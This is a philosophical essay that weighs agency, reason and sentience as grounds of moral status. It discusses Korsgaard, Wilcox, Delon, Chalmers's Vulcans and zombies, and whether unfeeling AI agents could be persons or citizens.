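An agent that reflects can also think about its own desires, like Frankfurt's smoker, who has a craving and wants not to act on it. An agent that acts on reasons in the full sense can ask whether a desire justifies acting, and change its plans if it doesn't. *Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard 2004) explains this ability by comparing people with other animals. The smell of a pie can make someone's mouth water and make her go to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action. A cat also acts when it chases a mouse, because it sees the mouse as something to chase. A puppy that has met a porcupine learns to see porcupines as things to avoid. But a person can notice that she is inclined to chase or avoid something, and ask whether she should.

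In Korsgaard's terms, the puppy shows intelligence and the person shows reason. She thinks people often confuse the two, as Mary Midgley did when she wondered how intelligent an animal would have to be for Kant to give it moral standing. If Korsgaard is right about Kant, a brilliant animal that never questioned its inclinations would have no such standing.

The table shows roughly which forms of agency each of four cases has.

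| | Pursues goals | Acts intentionally | Reflects on its desires | Judges reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | In a loose sense | No | No | No |
| Honeybee | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not | No |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Typical adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Philosophers also speak of "acting for a reason" in a much weaker sense. A dog that goes to its bowl because it wants food and expects to find some there acts for a reason in this sense, although it never asks whether the reason is a good one.

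### The argument from choice

Kant's followers have an argument for valuing agency that starts from something everyone does. Suppose Nina spends her weekends restoring a wooden boat. She buys varnish for the boat, and she wants the boat so that she can sail. The varnish is worth buying because of the boat, and the boat is worth restoring because of the sailing. But plenty of people hate sailing, and nobody has a duty to do it. It seems to be worth doing for Nina because she has chosen it. In outline, the argument continues like this:

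1. When someone chooses an end, she treats it as good.
2. Her ends are not good in themselves. They are good because she has chosen them.
3. So she must treat her choices as able to make things good.
4. Her power of rational choice doesn't get its value from some further end, since we could then ask what makes that end good.
5. So she must treat this power as valuable in itself.
6. Other people have the same power, so she must value theirs too.

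This regress argument traces value back from one condition to the next until it reaches something that needs no further condition. If it works, the choice of agency is not arbitrary, since anyone who values anything is already committed to that choice. Sebo (2019), in *Review of Fellow Creatures*, describes Korsgaard's theory, developed over several decades, as an attempt to show this.

Step 2 is doubtful. If Nina takes a pill for a headache, relief seems good because the headache hurts, and she chooses the pill for that reason. Her choice doesn't make the relief good. Korsgaard reads Kant as holding that we create values rather than discover them. People who think pain is bad regardless of what anyone chooses will reject this step.

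The move from step 3 to step 5 also needs defending, because a power to make things good might not be good itself. A registrar, for example, can make two people married without being married herself. The Kantian has a fair answer. Suppose Nina's friends hate boats but help with the sanding because the boat matters to her. They treat her caring about it as a reason to help, and this is one way of treating Nina herself as important. Korsgaard similarly says that regarding your own chosen ends as worth pursuing is part of respecting your own humanity.

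### My agency and yours

Step 6 is the hardest to defend. Nina and her neighbour Omar both want the last mooring in the harbour. Nina thinks getting it would be good for her, and she values her own ability to plan and choose. It doesn't seem to follow that she must value Omar's ability to do the same. A chess player who wants to win doesn't contradict herself by hoping her opponent loses, though he wants to win just as much.

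A Kantian can reply that people don't usually treat their own ends as good only from their own point of view. Korsgaard points out that "You are just using me!" is one of the most familiar moral protests. If Omar tricks Nina into giving up the mooring and she protests, she is saying that he had a reason not to trick her, not just that she wanted the mooring. Her being Nina means nothing to Omar, so the reason must be something like the fact that she, like him, has plans of her own.

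A consistent egoist could avoid this by never protesting, or by protesting only because it sometimes works. She would have no real complaint when others cheated her. Few people could live like that, but the position doesn't seem incoherent. The argument therefore shows that those who think others owe them something can't easily deny that they owe the same in return. This result is important but weaker than Kantians want, because the argument starts from a moral claim rather than from the mere fact that someone values something.

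### What people claim as animals

If rational choice were the only source of moral status, the argument would leave out animals, as Kant thought it should. Korsgaard thinks he misunderstood what his own argument implies. In her 2018 book, also called *Fellow Creatures*, she argues that we claim to be ends in themselves in two senses. As autonomous beings, we claim the standing to make laws for ourselves and one another. As beings for whom things can be good or bad, we also treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so as worth pursuing.

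The second claim is the one that covers animals. When Nina asks a dentist to treat her toothache, she thinks it matters because it is bad for her, not because she is a lawmaker, and a toothache can be bad for a dog in much the same way. Only a reasoning being can make such a claim, but the claim can cover beings that can't make it, just as a law that adults write can protect children. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Fellow Creatures*, a review of the book, reports Korsgaard's conclusion that no animal is a mere means, and that what happens to each matters "absolutely, if anything matters at all".

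A stricter Kantian could answer that Nina's toothache matters absolutely only because it belongs to someone who can also make laws. This seems wrong about toothache, because the pain would be no less bad for Nina if she lost the ability to reason. She has just as much reason now to want a dentist to treat her toothache if that happens.

But the extension changes what grounds moral status. Rational agency explains why people have to accept the conclusion, but the conclusion covers any being that has a good of its own. On this view, a hen matters because things can be good or bad for her, whether or not she chooses anything. Someone who wants to ground the hen's moral status in agency itself needs a different theory.

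### Whether every agent can feel

Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, proposes one. He holds that a being has moral status if and only if it can act intentionally. To avoid leaving out animals that feel but don't act, he argues that there are none, and that there are no agents without feeling either. He calls this the Co-Extension Thesis. The first half of his argument runs from feeling to agency:

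1. A being that can feel pleasure must have desires, because a pleasant feeling comes from satisfying a desire for something for its own sake.
2. A being with desires can also represent its surroundings, and a desire and a representation together can give it a reason to act.
3. Acting on such a reason is intentional, even if the agent doesn't deliberate.
4. So every being that can feel is an agent.

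Wilcox illustrates the first step with a cherry grower who tastes a cherry only to find out whether the crop is ripe. She wants the taste, but only as a means, so getting it gives her no pleasure. For the second step, he relies on mental maps. Someone may find a thing in her messy office at once but be unable to tell her partner over the phone where it is. Rats, turtles and fish seem to use maps of this kind, so they don't need beliefs they could put into words. For the third, he describes a professional tennis player who has no time to deliberate and may never be able to reconstruct why she played as she did, though we can still sensibly call a shot clever or ask why she tried it.

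Critics may say that an animal that can't review its desires is simply controlled by the strongest one. Wilcox, following Mark Rowlands, answers that reviewing desires doesn't solve this problem. If a first desire can control us, so can the second desire that makes us reject it, and the same problem arises if we add a third. This is a good reply to the claim that reflection gives us a special kind of control. Reflection may still be valuable for other reasons, such as letting people give up a goal because it is unfair to someone else.

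In the second half of the argument, Wilcox reasons from agency to feeling. An agent can't want everything as a means to something else. Someone who wants to open the fridge to get food must want food, and this chain of desires must end in something wanted for its own sake. Wilcox holds that satisfying a desire of that kind produces pleasure, so any agent can feel pleasure. He applies this even to an imaginary being with no body that wants only to solve arithmetic problems.

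This half of Wilcox's argument is much weaker. The theories of pleasure he relies on imply that pleasure requires a satisfied desire, but not that every satisfied desire brings pleasure. Wilcox also accepts that a desire need not feel like anything. Semler gives the example of Thea, a teacher who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Wanting the marker needn't feel like anything, and Semler thinks the same may be true of her deeper aim of sharing what she knows. If the role of desires is to combine with beliefs to produce action, a being might have desires and feel nothing.

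Wilcox also has to explain how his theory differs from the view that sentience grounds moral status. He answers that agency supports duties that sentience doesn't. Suppose an old dog likes to swim in a cold pond, but would be slightly more comfortable if its owner kept it at home. If only feelings matter, the owner has nothing to regret in keeping it at home. On Wilcox's account, the owner has some reason to let the dog do what it wants even if it would be a little worse off, but not if it would come to serious harm. Many people who live with animals would agree.

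So the theories differ more about what we owe to animals than about why anything matters. When Wilcox explains why a car's need for oil doesn't matter morally, he says that cars and daffodils "completely lack subjective experience of the world", which is also what a defender of sentience would say. If he had said instead that they have no desires, he would have had to explain why an unfelt desire should matter more than a need for oil.

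### Agents that may feel nothing

In *Agential value*, Nicolas Delon denies that agency and sentience have to go together, and holds that each is enough for moral status without the other. He argues that all and only welfare subjects, meaning anything for which life can go well or badly, have moral status. He adds that some things are good or bad for a subject because of how they affect its aims, or because they involve exercising its agency, as exploring and playing do. He concludes that an agent can have morally significant interests that come from its agency, and that it is bad for the agent if others frustrate them.

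Delon and colleagues apply this to insects and their relatives. They point out that much human behaviour doesn't depend on awareness. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, say they can't see an object but can often tell where it is or which way it is moving. People also learn and make some complex decisions without being aware of how. An insect might likewise pursue its goals without feeling anything. An ant that avoids something it associates with injury represents that thing as bad in a way that guides its behaviour. Delon and colleagues think this is enough for the ant to have interests, whether or not anyone discovers that ants can feel.

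The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees that such animals are agents with interests that we can thwart, but denies that this gives them moral claims against us. His position shows that both sides can accept the same facts about ants and still disagree about whether an unfelt aim matters.

A clear advantage of Delon's view over Wilcox's is that it can't exclude any being that feels, because it adds a second ground of moral status without replacing the first. If there were an animal that could suffer but had no goals, Delon would still give it moral status. The drawback is that his view may include too much, since he accepts that robots could have moral status without feeling anything.

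### Citizens without feelings

Delon's agents can be very simple. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a being with highly developed agency could be our equal without having any experiences. They start from the two capacities that Rawls used to explain human equality, as he later presented them in *Political Liberalism*. Rawls wanted rules that citizens could share despite disagreeing about religion and philosophy, so he tried to describe a citizen without relying on any disputed theory of the mind or soul.

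On this political conception, a person is anyone who has a sense of justice and a conception of the good. A sense of justice is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. A conception of the good is a view of what makes one's life worth living, and a person must be able to form, revise and pursue one. A being without a sense of justice wouldn't respect other people's claims, and a being without a conception of the good would have nothing to gain by cooperating and no ends for others to interfere with.

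Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience. A sense of justice is the harder case, because citizens must act from fair principles and not merely in line with them. They think Rawls was worried about people who keep the rules only while it suits them, although the requirement can sound like one about inner feeling. Committed citizens would keep the rules even when they could gain by cheating, and an unfeeling system could be just as reliable. The system would also have to understand the principles and apply them to new cases, since even a turnstile can enforce a rule reliably.

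For the second capacity, they describe an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't count her own happiness as part of what would make her life go well. Rawls would accept this as a conception of the good. They argue that if a conception of the good needn't mention feelings, a being without feelings could have one. The example shows that a person's aims needn't include feelings, but since the artist presumably has feelings, it doesn't show that aims could matter to someone who had none.

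Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any present AI system has the two capacities. They find current systems too inconstant, and think it fanciful that such a system could pursue a conception of the good as a person does over a lifetime. They expect developers would have to build the capacities in deliberately. They also don't think artificial persons should have exactly the same rights as humans. It isn't clear, for example, how many votes to give a citizen who can make copies of itself.

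Much of their case depends on Rawls's aim of staying neutral between disputed theories. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that the state shouldn't make sentience a condition of citizenship, because people disagree about what it is and which beings have it. But the state can't avoid taking a position. Giving an unfeeling system a share of public money goes against the view of citizens who think there is nobody there to benefit, and refusing goes against the view of those who think there is somebody. The political conception was also never a complete account of moral status. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say, Rawls didn't mean it to explain why animals matter.

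### As sentient as a shrimp

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have another argument, which doesn't depend on neutrality. Suppose a system has both capacities but feels nothing, and its designers then make it as sentient as a shrimp, changing nothing else. If persons must be sentient, and the system had no moral status before, the upgrade turns something with the standing of a chair into a full and equal citizen. They think this is wildly out of proportion, because whatever grounds a status should be as weighty as the status, and experience that gives a shrimp very little status couldn't give the system so much.

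One reply is that a small condition can make a large difference if it brings something else into effect. Connecting a missing wire can make a radio play, but the wire doesn't produce the music alone and couldn't play any without the radio. Similarly, the system's plans and principles might make it a person, while sentience allows them to matter to it. A shrimp is sentient but has no such plans, so it isn't a person.

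This reply shows that the argument from proportion isn't decisive, but the wire has to connect the system's feelings to its aims. If the upgrade gave the system only a faint sensation of warmth, unconnected with anything it was trying to do, it would be hard to see how its plans had begun to matter to it. A defender of sentience should therefore require that the system feel something about how its own life is going. That is a much larger change than the one in the example, and it is not absurd for such a change to make a large moral difference.

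A defender could instead require a certain amount of sentience, perhaps as much as humans have. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that a being that had both capacities but fell just short of the minimum would have no claim to citizenship, even if it could suffer as much as an otter. If rights rose with the amount of sentience, a man whose pleasures and pains were unusually faint would have fewer rights than his neighbours. These are good objections to basing citizenship or rights on how much someone feels, but they don't affect the view that a person must have some feelings about her own life.

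The argument from proportion can also be turned against Howells-Whitaker and Lazar. A system might fall just short of the minimum sense of justice, improve slightly, and become a citizen. They reply that this minimum has a rationale, because a being below it can't take part in fair cooperation. But people cooperate more or less well, and small children can already share toys and take turns. A reason for having a minimum doesn't show that a tiny step across it should change so much. Ebert made this complaint about thresholds in general.

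### Bad for no one

The most serious objection to all these views is that if an agent feels nothing, frustrating its goals is bad for no one. We can say that a chess program that loses has failed to reach its goal, just as we can say that a car needs oil, but neither description seems to show that anything has gone badly *for* the program or the car.

Delon and colleagues answer that, on some theories of welfare, an agent benefits from getting what it aims at, whether or not it feels satisfaction. They add that an agent may register a result as one to avoid and change its plans without feeling anything. This makes an ant quite different from a car, which doesn't register its need for oil in a way that guides what it does. However, a car with a warning light and an engine that shuts itself down does something similar. Registering a result as bad changes what happens next, but that alone can't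 explain why the result would be bad for whatever registers it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply to one version of the objection, that an unfeeling agent's successes can't be good for it because it feels nothing about them. They say this worry usually protects people from philosophers who claim to know what is good for them. If a woman says that fame means nothing to her, we shouldn't insist that it makes her life better. They think it would be perverse to use the same worry to overrule an agent that can say what it values and revise its view for good reasons.

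This argument works only if there is someone to overrule. A driver who ignores her satnav isn't being paternalistic towards it, even though it keeps repeating the instruction to turn round. An agent that could explain and reconsider its goals would be far more sophisticated, and we might well hesitate to dismiss what it told us. But the argument assumes that the agent has the authority of a subject whose life can go well or badly, which is the point in dispute.

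Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that there could be individuals for whom nothing is good or bad, but who deserve respect because they are autonomous. On this view, we could wrong such individuals without harming them, because wronging someone doesn't require harming them. If Omar reads Nina's diary and she never finds out, he may do her no harm, but he still wrongs her. A doctor who operates on a competent patient despite her refusal wrongs her even if the operation does her good.

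This is the best of the answers, because we can accept it without explaining how an unfelt failure could be bad for an agent. It is still not conclusive, because Nina and the patient are people whose lives can go well or badly, and our sense that others must respect their choices may depend on that. Another drawback is that it can justify protecting only autonomous agents. That would exclude bees and ants, the animals that Delon's view seemed likely to help.

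Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, mention the worry that a goal given to a system by its designer isn't really the system's own. They suggest testing whether the system keeps its commitments when nobody is instructing it and when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and whether it revises them in response to reasons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that people also get many of their values from their upbringing. That seems right, and the fact that a goal began in someone else's plans is no reason to dismiss it. But a goal could pass all these tests even if nobody felt anything when it failed.

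### Duties without claims

Semler argues that a robot without consciousness could in principle be a moral agent, since it could act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. Toddlers can act but aren't yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. If Semler is right, the robot could be responsible for breaking a promise even though a toddler could not. That difference doesn't by itself settle which of them we may hurt, and we plainly may not hurt the toddler. This gives reason to be careful about inferring that a being with a sense of justice must have moral status, on the grounds that we must owe something to any being that owes us something.

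Semler notes that many philosophers think a company can be a moral agent without being conscious. People blame an oil company for a spill and expect it to pay for the damage. But if its owners wind it up on fair terms for its staff and creditors, hardly anyone thinks they have wronged the company itself.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would reply that cooperation makes a difference. They imagine unfeeling agents who have worked alongside humans, kept all the rules and helped produce the wealth that everyone is now dividing. The humans tell them, "you may put in but you cannot take out". This does sound like exploitation. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that the agents could use a share to buy the computing power their projects need. But a company can also use money for its projects. The refusal is unfair only if the agents are the kind of beings that can be treated unfairly, and being good at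 following fair rules doesn't prove that they are.

### Too few agents or too many

Agency is a much better candidate than colour vision because it helps explain why some kinds of treatment are wrong. Caging an animal that is trying to get out is wrong partly because it is trying to get out. Agency is less good at explaining why causing pain is wrong. Wilcox can say that a hen in pain has a frustrated desire for the pain to stop. But the hen wants it to stop because it hurts, and the hurting seems to matter first.

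Agency is not unique to humans, since dogs, and perhaps bees, can act intentionally. More demanding forms of agency look more human-centred. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that human dignity rests on our higher faculties rather than on what we share with shrimp, and joke that they have yet to meet a chimpanzee that can obey Kant's moral law. They also acknowledge that people have often called some feature of reason uniquely human and then found it in many animals. Fair cooperation requires these faculties, which gives their standard a rationale apart from human vanity. But this explains who can be a partner in cooperation better than it explains who matters.

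The demanding forms also leave out Ella, the infant who will never reason, and at first every other newborn too. Korsgaard says that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities are still rational beings, whose reason is undeveloped or doesn't work well, but she doesn't defend this in the 2004 lecture. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that Rawls counted children because they have the potential to develop the two capacities, and that he put off any full discussion of people who lack that potential. Neither suggestion explains what about Ella herself gives her the status of someone who reasons. Korsgaard can say that Ella matters because things can be good or bad for her, but this reason applies equally to a dog.

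Intentional action is easier to find in Ella. She may turn towards a voice or reach for a blanket, and on Wilcox's view her ability to feel already shows that she is an agent. But the less a theory requires for agency, the more things qualify. Some thermostats learn when people usually come home and how quickly the house warms up, and use this to decide when to start the heating. Such a thermostat represents its surroundings, learns from results and chooses when to act. Delon and colleagues suggest that agency may require a minimum of flexibility and of coordination between representations, which insects meet. But both come in degrees, and engineers could give a thermostat more of each without making anyone think it had begun to matter morally.

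Delon could follow Kagan and let the strength of a being's claims vary with its agency, so that we would owe almost nothing to a thermostat. A mistake about the minimum would then matter less, but we would still have a slight reason, for the thermostat's own sake, not to open a window on a cold day. Wilcox can avoid this result by saying that no thermostat is really an agent, because none can feel. Many people would give the same reason for ignoring the thermostat's goals, but then its inability to feel explains why we owe it nothing, which agency was supposed to explain.

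## Sentience, and whether it is one more arbitrary capacity

Anyone who ignores a thermostat's goals because it can't feel is relying on the old idea that only beings that can feel matter morally. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational and more sociable than a month-old baby. He concluded that we should ask about animals "Can they suffer?" rather than whether they can reason or talk.

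Singer argues that the ability to suffer or enjoy things is "a prerequisite for having interests at all", so if a being lacks it, there is nothing for anyone else to take into account. Suppose a gardener goes away in a dry summer and leaves a dog and an oak without water. Both will deteriorate, and the dog will suffer from thirst. As far as anyone knows, the oak has no point of view from which the damage could be bad.

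This argument makes two claims. The first is that being able to feel pain or pleasure is enough for moral status. Hardly anyone finds this arbitrary, because the fact that a kick hurts explains what is wrong with kicking. The second is that nothing else is enough. This excludes oaks, and perhaps ants and machines, so a critic could compare it with the claim that only intelligent beings matter.

### Seeing without feeling

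Singer uses "sentience" for the capacity to feel good or bad, but many philosophers use it for consciousness in general. Someone who looks at a grey wall may have an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A being that could have only such experiences would have moral status if consciousness is enough for it, but not if moral status requires the capacity to feel good or bad.

David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls these views consciousness sentientism and affective sentientism. He is sympathetic to the first but doesn't think it is obviously correct. He thinks the second is "near-obviously false". He tests both on several imaginary beings, which the table compares with a human and a chicken.

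| | Conscious | Feels good or bad | Has goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulcan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zombie | No | No | Arguably |
| Blob that sometimes experiences brightness | Yes | No | No |

A philosophical zombie is as much like a human as possible but has no experiences. It talks, goes to work and pulls its hand out of a flame, but it feels no pain. Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that will kill whoever is tied to one of two tracks. If one human is on one track and one zombie is on the other, he judges strongly that we should save the human. If there are five zombies instead of one, he would still save the human, though his judgement is weaker, only reasonably strong. He then imagines a choice between saving one conscious chicken and saving a planet of zombies, leaving aside any good the zombies could do for others. People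 disagree about this case, and his own intuitions are "quite unclear".

If he had to choose, he would kill the chicken rather than the zombies. He is inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but he isn't certain. If there is even one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, it would be reasonable to save a thousand zombies rather than one chicken, and a planet could have billions of zombies.

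Chalmers is most confident about the cases that prove least. Saving one human rather than one zombie shows only that consciousness counts for something, and saving one human rather than five zombies suggests that zombies matter much less than we do. Only the chicken case tests whether a being without experiences matters at all. Chalmers accepts that intelligence, reason or agency might give a zombie some moral status, much as some environmental philosophers think trees have it.

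It is also hard to imagine a zombie properly. A zombie on the track would scream and beg, and we can hardly picture this without picturing someone who is afraid. If we hesitate about the planet, we may have half forgotten that nobody there feels anything. The word "zombie" may instead make us hesitate less, because it suggests horror films.

### A life without pleasure or pain

Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious but never feel anything good or bad. He names them after a people in *Star Trek*, who have feelings but have learned to control them. A Vulcan in his sense sees, thinks and acts. She doesn't eat for pleasure or lose her temper, but she may devote her life to astronomy because she judges it important. As far as Chalmers knows, no actual person is like this, though some come closer than others. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, for example, can't feel physical pain and has little or no fear,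 anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of good experiences.

Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous for a driver to kill a Vulcan to save an hour, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. These judgements are clear to him, unlike his judgement about the chicken. He thinks a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's, although if we had to choose between a Vulcan and a human, the joy or suffering ahead of the human might decide the choice.

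He supports this with an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. Suppose the best day of a man's life is only slightly pleasant and the worst only slightly unpleasant. If he matters as much as anyone else, then the tiny difference in feeling between him and a Vulcan must make a huge moral difference, and Chalmers asks how it could. If he matters only a fraction as much, then real people who feel less strongly than their neighbours matter less than they do. Chalmers thinks this is obviously false and, again, monstrous.

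The first half of this argument resembles the one about the system that becomes as sentient as a shrimp, and the reply is the same. The man's feelings about his life, even if faint, may be what allows his plans to matter to him.

The second half is harder to answer. A defender of affective sentientism can say that the man has the same moral status as anyone else, but loses less when he has a toothache. This claim is about the size of his loss, as with Ruth and Tom, so it isn't monstrous. But suppose that he and a more excitable neighbour are both drowning. If only feelings make a life worth living, he would lose very little by dying, yet few of us would save the neighbour first for that reason. This counts against the view that only feelings make a life go well, but a defender of affective sentientism doesn't have to hold that view.

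### Whether a Vulcan wants anything

Some philosophers think Vulcans are impossible, because every experience feels at least slightly good or bad. Chalmers replies that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that if feelings can be positive or negative, there should be a neutral point between them. This shows that a single experience can be neutral, but it doesn't quite show that a mind could have only neutral experiences.

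A more important objection is that Vulcans have no desires. On a theory that Galen Strawson and Declan Smithies defend, wanting something involves feeling pleased at getting it, or perhaps at expecting to get it. A Vulcan never feels pleased, so on this theory she wants nothing. If a being without desires has no interests, she has no moral status either. Smithies also argues that nobody has a good reason to act unless feelings are somehow involved. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on any radio he finds but has no wish to hear the news or enjoy the music. The man seems to have no good reason to do this, and we would hardly feel obliged to help him reach a radio.

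Chalmers answers that the Vulcan astronomer is not like this man, because she thinks her work is important. People also do many dull things that bring them no pleasure. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking, and argue that they depend on different brain systems and that each can occur without the other. Chalmers concludes that a Vulcan has desires based on judgements instead of feelings, and that these matter about as much as other desires.

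This is a good answer, but it makes zombies harder to exclude. Chalmers allows that a zombie could have such desires too. He thinks they are enough for moral status in a conscious being, but he doesn't have the same intuition about a zombie. He suggests that things can be meaningful, and so valuable, only to a conscious being. Yet it isn't obvious why being able to see blue should make an unfelt ambition matter. If the astronomer's experiences had nothing to do with astronomy, her ambition would seem to matter no more than a zombie's. Her case is persuasive because she consciously thinks about her work. Chalmers agrees that conscious thought and action explain his judgement about Vulcans.

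Chalmers finds it attractive to say that consciousness of any kind gives a being some moral status and that conscious thought gives it full moral status, although he doesn't think either claim is obvious. The second claim would raise many of the same problems as grounding moral status in reason. Ella may never think in the required way, and we would have to decide how much thinking is enough. Chalmers adds that if other animals think consciously, he might need further conditions for full status.

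Luke Roelofs proposes, as a compromise, that a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it. These can be feelings or judgements about what is worth doing, so Vulcans qualify. Chalmers prefers this view to affective sentientism but suspects it is still too strict. He thinks it would be very seriously wrong to kill a being whose only conscious states were thoughts about mathematics or philosophy, even if nothing motivated it to act.

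The dispute about feelings may matter in practice. Chalmers thinks nearly all conscious animals probably also have feelings, but he thinks it quite possible that engineers will build conscious AI systems before they build any that feel pleasure or pain. Affective sentientism would permit us to treat such systems as tools, and if Chalmers is right, this could be a moral catastrophe.

### Nothing good and nothing bad

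Smithies also describes a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. He thinks it has no moral status, because nobody can make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to disagree, but he is much less sure about this case than about Vulcans.

In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, Willem van der Deijl (2025) gives a reason to include even the blob. He uses "sentience" to mean consciousness in general, and argues that all and only conscious beings have moral status. But he thinks the usual explanations of this view are wrong.

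Two cases that Van der Deijl imagines count against the explanation that consciousness matters morally because it is good for whoever has it. Constanze has an illness that prevents her from feeling pleasure, and something slightly bad in her experience always cancels out any good that being conscious does her. Peaks has wonderful and horrendous experiences that balance exactly. Consciousness isn't valuable on the whole to either of them, but both plainly matter. If we could easily cure Constanze, we would wrong her by refusing.

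Another explanation is that consciousness gives a being the capacity for a good or bad life. If this capacity is an ability the being could use now, Constanze lacks it. If it includes abilities the being could gain through treatment, Constanze has it, but so do a frozen embryo and a computer that engineers could one day make conscious.

We could try to count only abilities that depend on parts of a person's own brain. Van der Deijl answers with the case of El, who has to stay awake during an operation. One drug would act on the parts of her brain that make experiences pleasant or unpleasant, so that she felt neither pleasure nor displeasure. A newer treatment would remove those parts and put them back afterwards. Her experience would be the same in both cases, so it is hard to believe she would keep her moral status with the drug and lose it with the newer treatment.

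Van der Deijl's own explanation is that every conscious being has a level of welfare, even if it is zero. Having a level of zero is different from having no level, much as having an empty bank account is different from having no account. Suppose we could either make an unconscious robot conscious, with a mostly pleasant life ahead of it, or give the same life to a conscious being that has never felt anything good or bad. He thinks choosing the robot would be unfair to the conscious being, because that being is already there to benefit.

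This seems right, but perhaps only because the being has something to gain. A blob that no treatment could benefit would also have a welfare level of zero, and it is hard to say what anyone could owe it. The view also has trouble with dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia. Someone in either state experiences nothing, so it is unclear why she has a level of welfare at all. Van der Deijl could say that her brain can still support experience, but he would then be relying on capacities again. He also assumes that the robot has no level of welfare, however well its plans are going, which Delon would deny.

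### Turning the charge round

Kagan has objected to Singer that if counting only humans is a prejudice, counting only beings that can feel might be one too. Singer could reply that almost everyone has the intuition that sentience matters. But Kagan thinks almost everyone also has the intuition that being human matters, and Singer dismisses that one.

Andrew Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, tries to show where the comparison fails. He too is concerned with consciousness in general. The usual argument against favouring humans goes like this:

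1. Equal interests matter equally.
2. Speciesism gives the interests of humans more weight than the equal interests of other animals.
3. So speciesism is false.

A critic could replace "humans" with "conscious beings" and "other animals" with "unconscious things", and get an argument of the same form against sentientism. Lee objects that the new argument works only if unconscious things have interests. He thinks some nonhumans clearly do, but no unconscious thing clearly does. For example, an octopus in pain is worse off, whereas it is controversial whether anything can be good or bad for a plant or a company.

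Lee uses "clearly" to mean that almost everyone accepts the claim and that it has wide support in the literature. He found only one contemporary philosopher, R. G. Frey, who argued that only humans have interests, and Frey seems to have changed his mind later. Many philosophers, however, hold that only conscious beings have interests. Lee finds the same pattern in accounts of what makes a life go well. Some philosophers think satisfied desires, knowledge or friendship can make a life go better even though they aren't experiences, but others have argued that only a conscious being can have each of these.

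So Lee's sentientist can deny that unconscious things have any interests, which is different from discounting their interests the way a racist discounts the interests of other races. Lee defines sentientism as the view that consciousness is what makes something a being whose life can go well or badly. It isn't enough that only conscious beings have interests. Nearly everyone agrees that fundamental particles such as quarks have none, but nobody thinks that we matter because we are not fundamental particles.

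### Whether this begs the question

People who ground moral status in agency may object that Lee assumes what he needs to prove. Delon thinks an ant could have interests even if it felt nothing, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the same about artificial persons.

Lee expects this objection. He says he is trying to show only that the argument against speciesism doesn't carry over to sentientism, not that unconscious things have no interests. For that, it is enough that the argument against sentientism needs a much more doubtful assumption than the original. He seems to be right. Before Delon can accuse Singer of a prejudice against unfeeling ants, he has to show that such ants would have interests for Singer to ignore.

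But the asymmetry depends on what most people accept, which can change. If everyone had believed that animals are machines without feeling, the view usually attributed to Descartes, no nonhuman would clearly have had interests in Lee's sense. Excluding dogs would then have seemed as reasonable as excluding unfeeling robots seems to most people now, although the dogs' pain would have been just as real.

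Not everyone agrees today, either. In a comment on how we should treat arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, Neil Levy suggests that we stop assuming a being must be conscious to have moral standing. He thinks mental states that may not involve any experience can provide much of the basis for moral standing, and that it is harder to doubt that arthropods have these states than that they are conscious. Someone who agrees with Levy can accept everything Lee says about the two arguments and still reject sentientism.

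She can't easily call sentientism arbitrary, however, because there is a reason to choose sentience over, say, colour vision. A being with experiences has a point of view from which things can go well or badly. Defenders of agency explain differently what makes things good or bad for a being, but that disagreement doesn't make either explanation arbitrary.

### If the mind is material

In *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer argues that we should stop relying on consciousness in ethics altogether. He assumes materialism, the view that minds consist only of ordinary physical processes, and thinks that if it is true, phenomenal consciousness is probably not especially important morally. People treat consciousness as a "magic bullet" that settles which beings matter, even though they disagree about what it is. He compares this to people agreeing that we must obey God's will while disagreeing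 about what God wants.

Pain seems, to the person feeling it, to be something simple that she knows directly and that is unlike anything physical, including activity in the brain. If materialism is true, nothing matches this description. One response is illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Kammerer says that if illusionism is true, phenomenal consciousness can't be the ground of anything. *Defending Sentientism* replies that illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish accept that people suffer and deny only that suffering is what most philosophers take it to be.

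This is a fair reply, but Kammerer has two further arguments that apply to whatever physical process suffering turns out to be. One is about animals whose brains differ from ours. Suppose scientists find that people are conscious of something when their brains broadcast information about it to many systems, such as those for memory, speech and decisions. A crow's brain might also broadcast information, but to fewer systems and without a cortex like ours. According to materialism, there is no further ingredient that the crow either has or lacks. Its brain does something partly like what ours do, and whether we call this "consciousness" may just be a decision about how to use the word. But it would be very strange if a decision about how to use a word settled whether we may hurt crows.

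His other argument is about how we know that pain is bad. Most of us think we can tell just by paying attention to a pain. But if paying attention gives us false beliefs about what pain is, we have less reason to trust the beliefs it gives us about pain's value. The belief that pain is bad could still be true, but it would be more like our other moral beliefs, and people have often been confidently wrong about those, as many ancient Greeks were about slavery.

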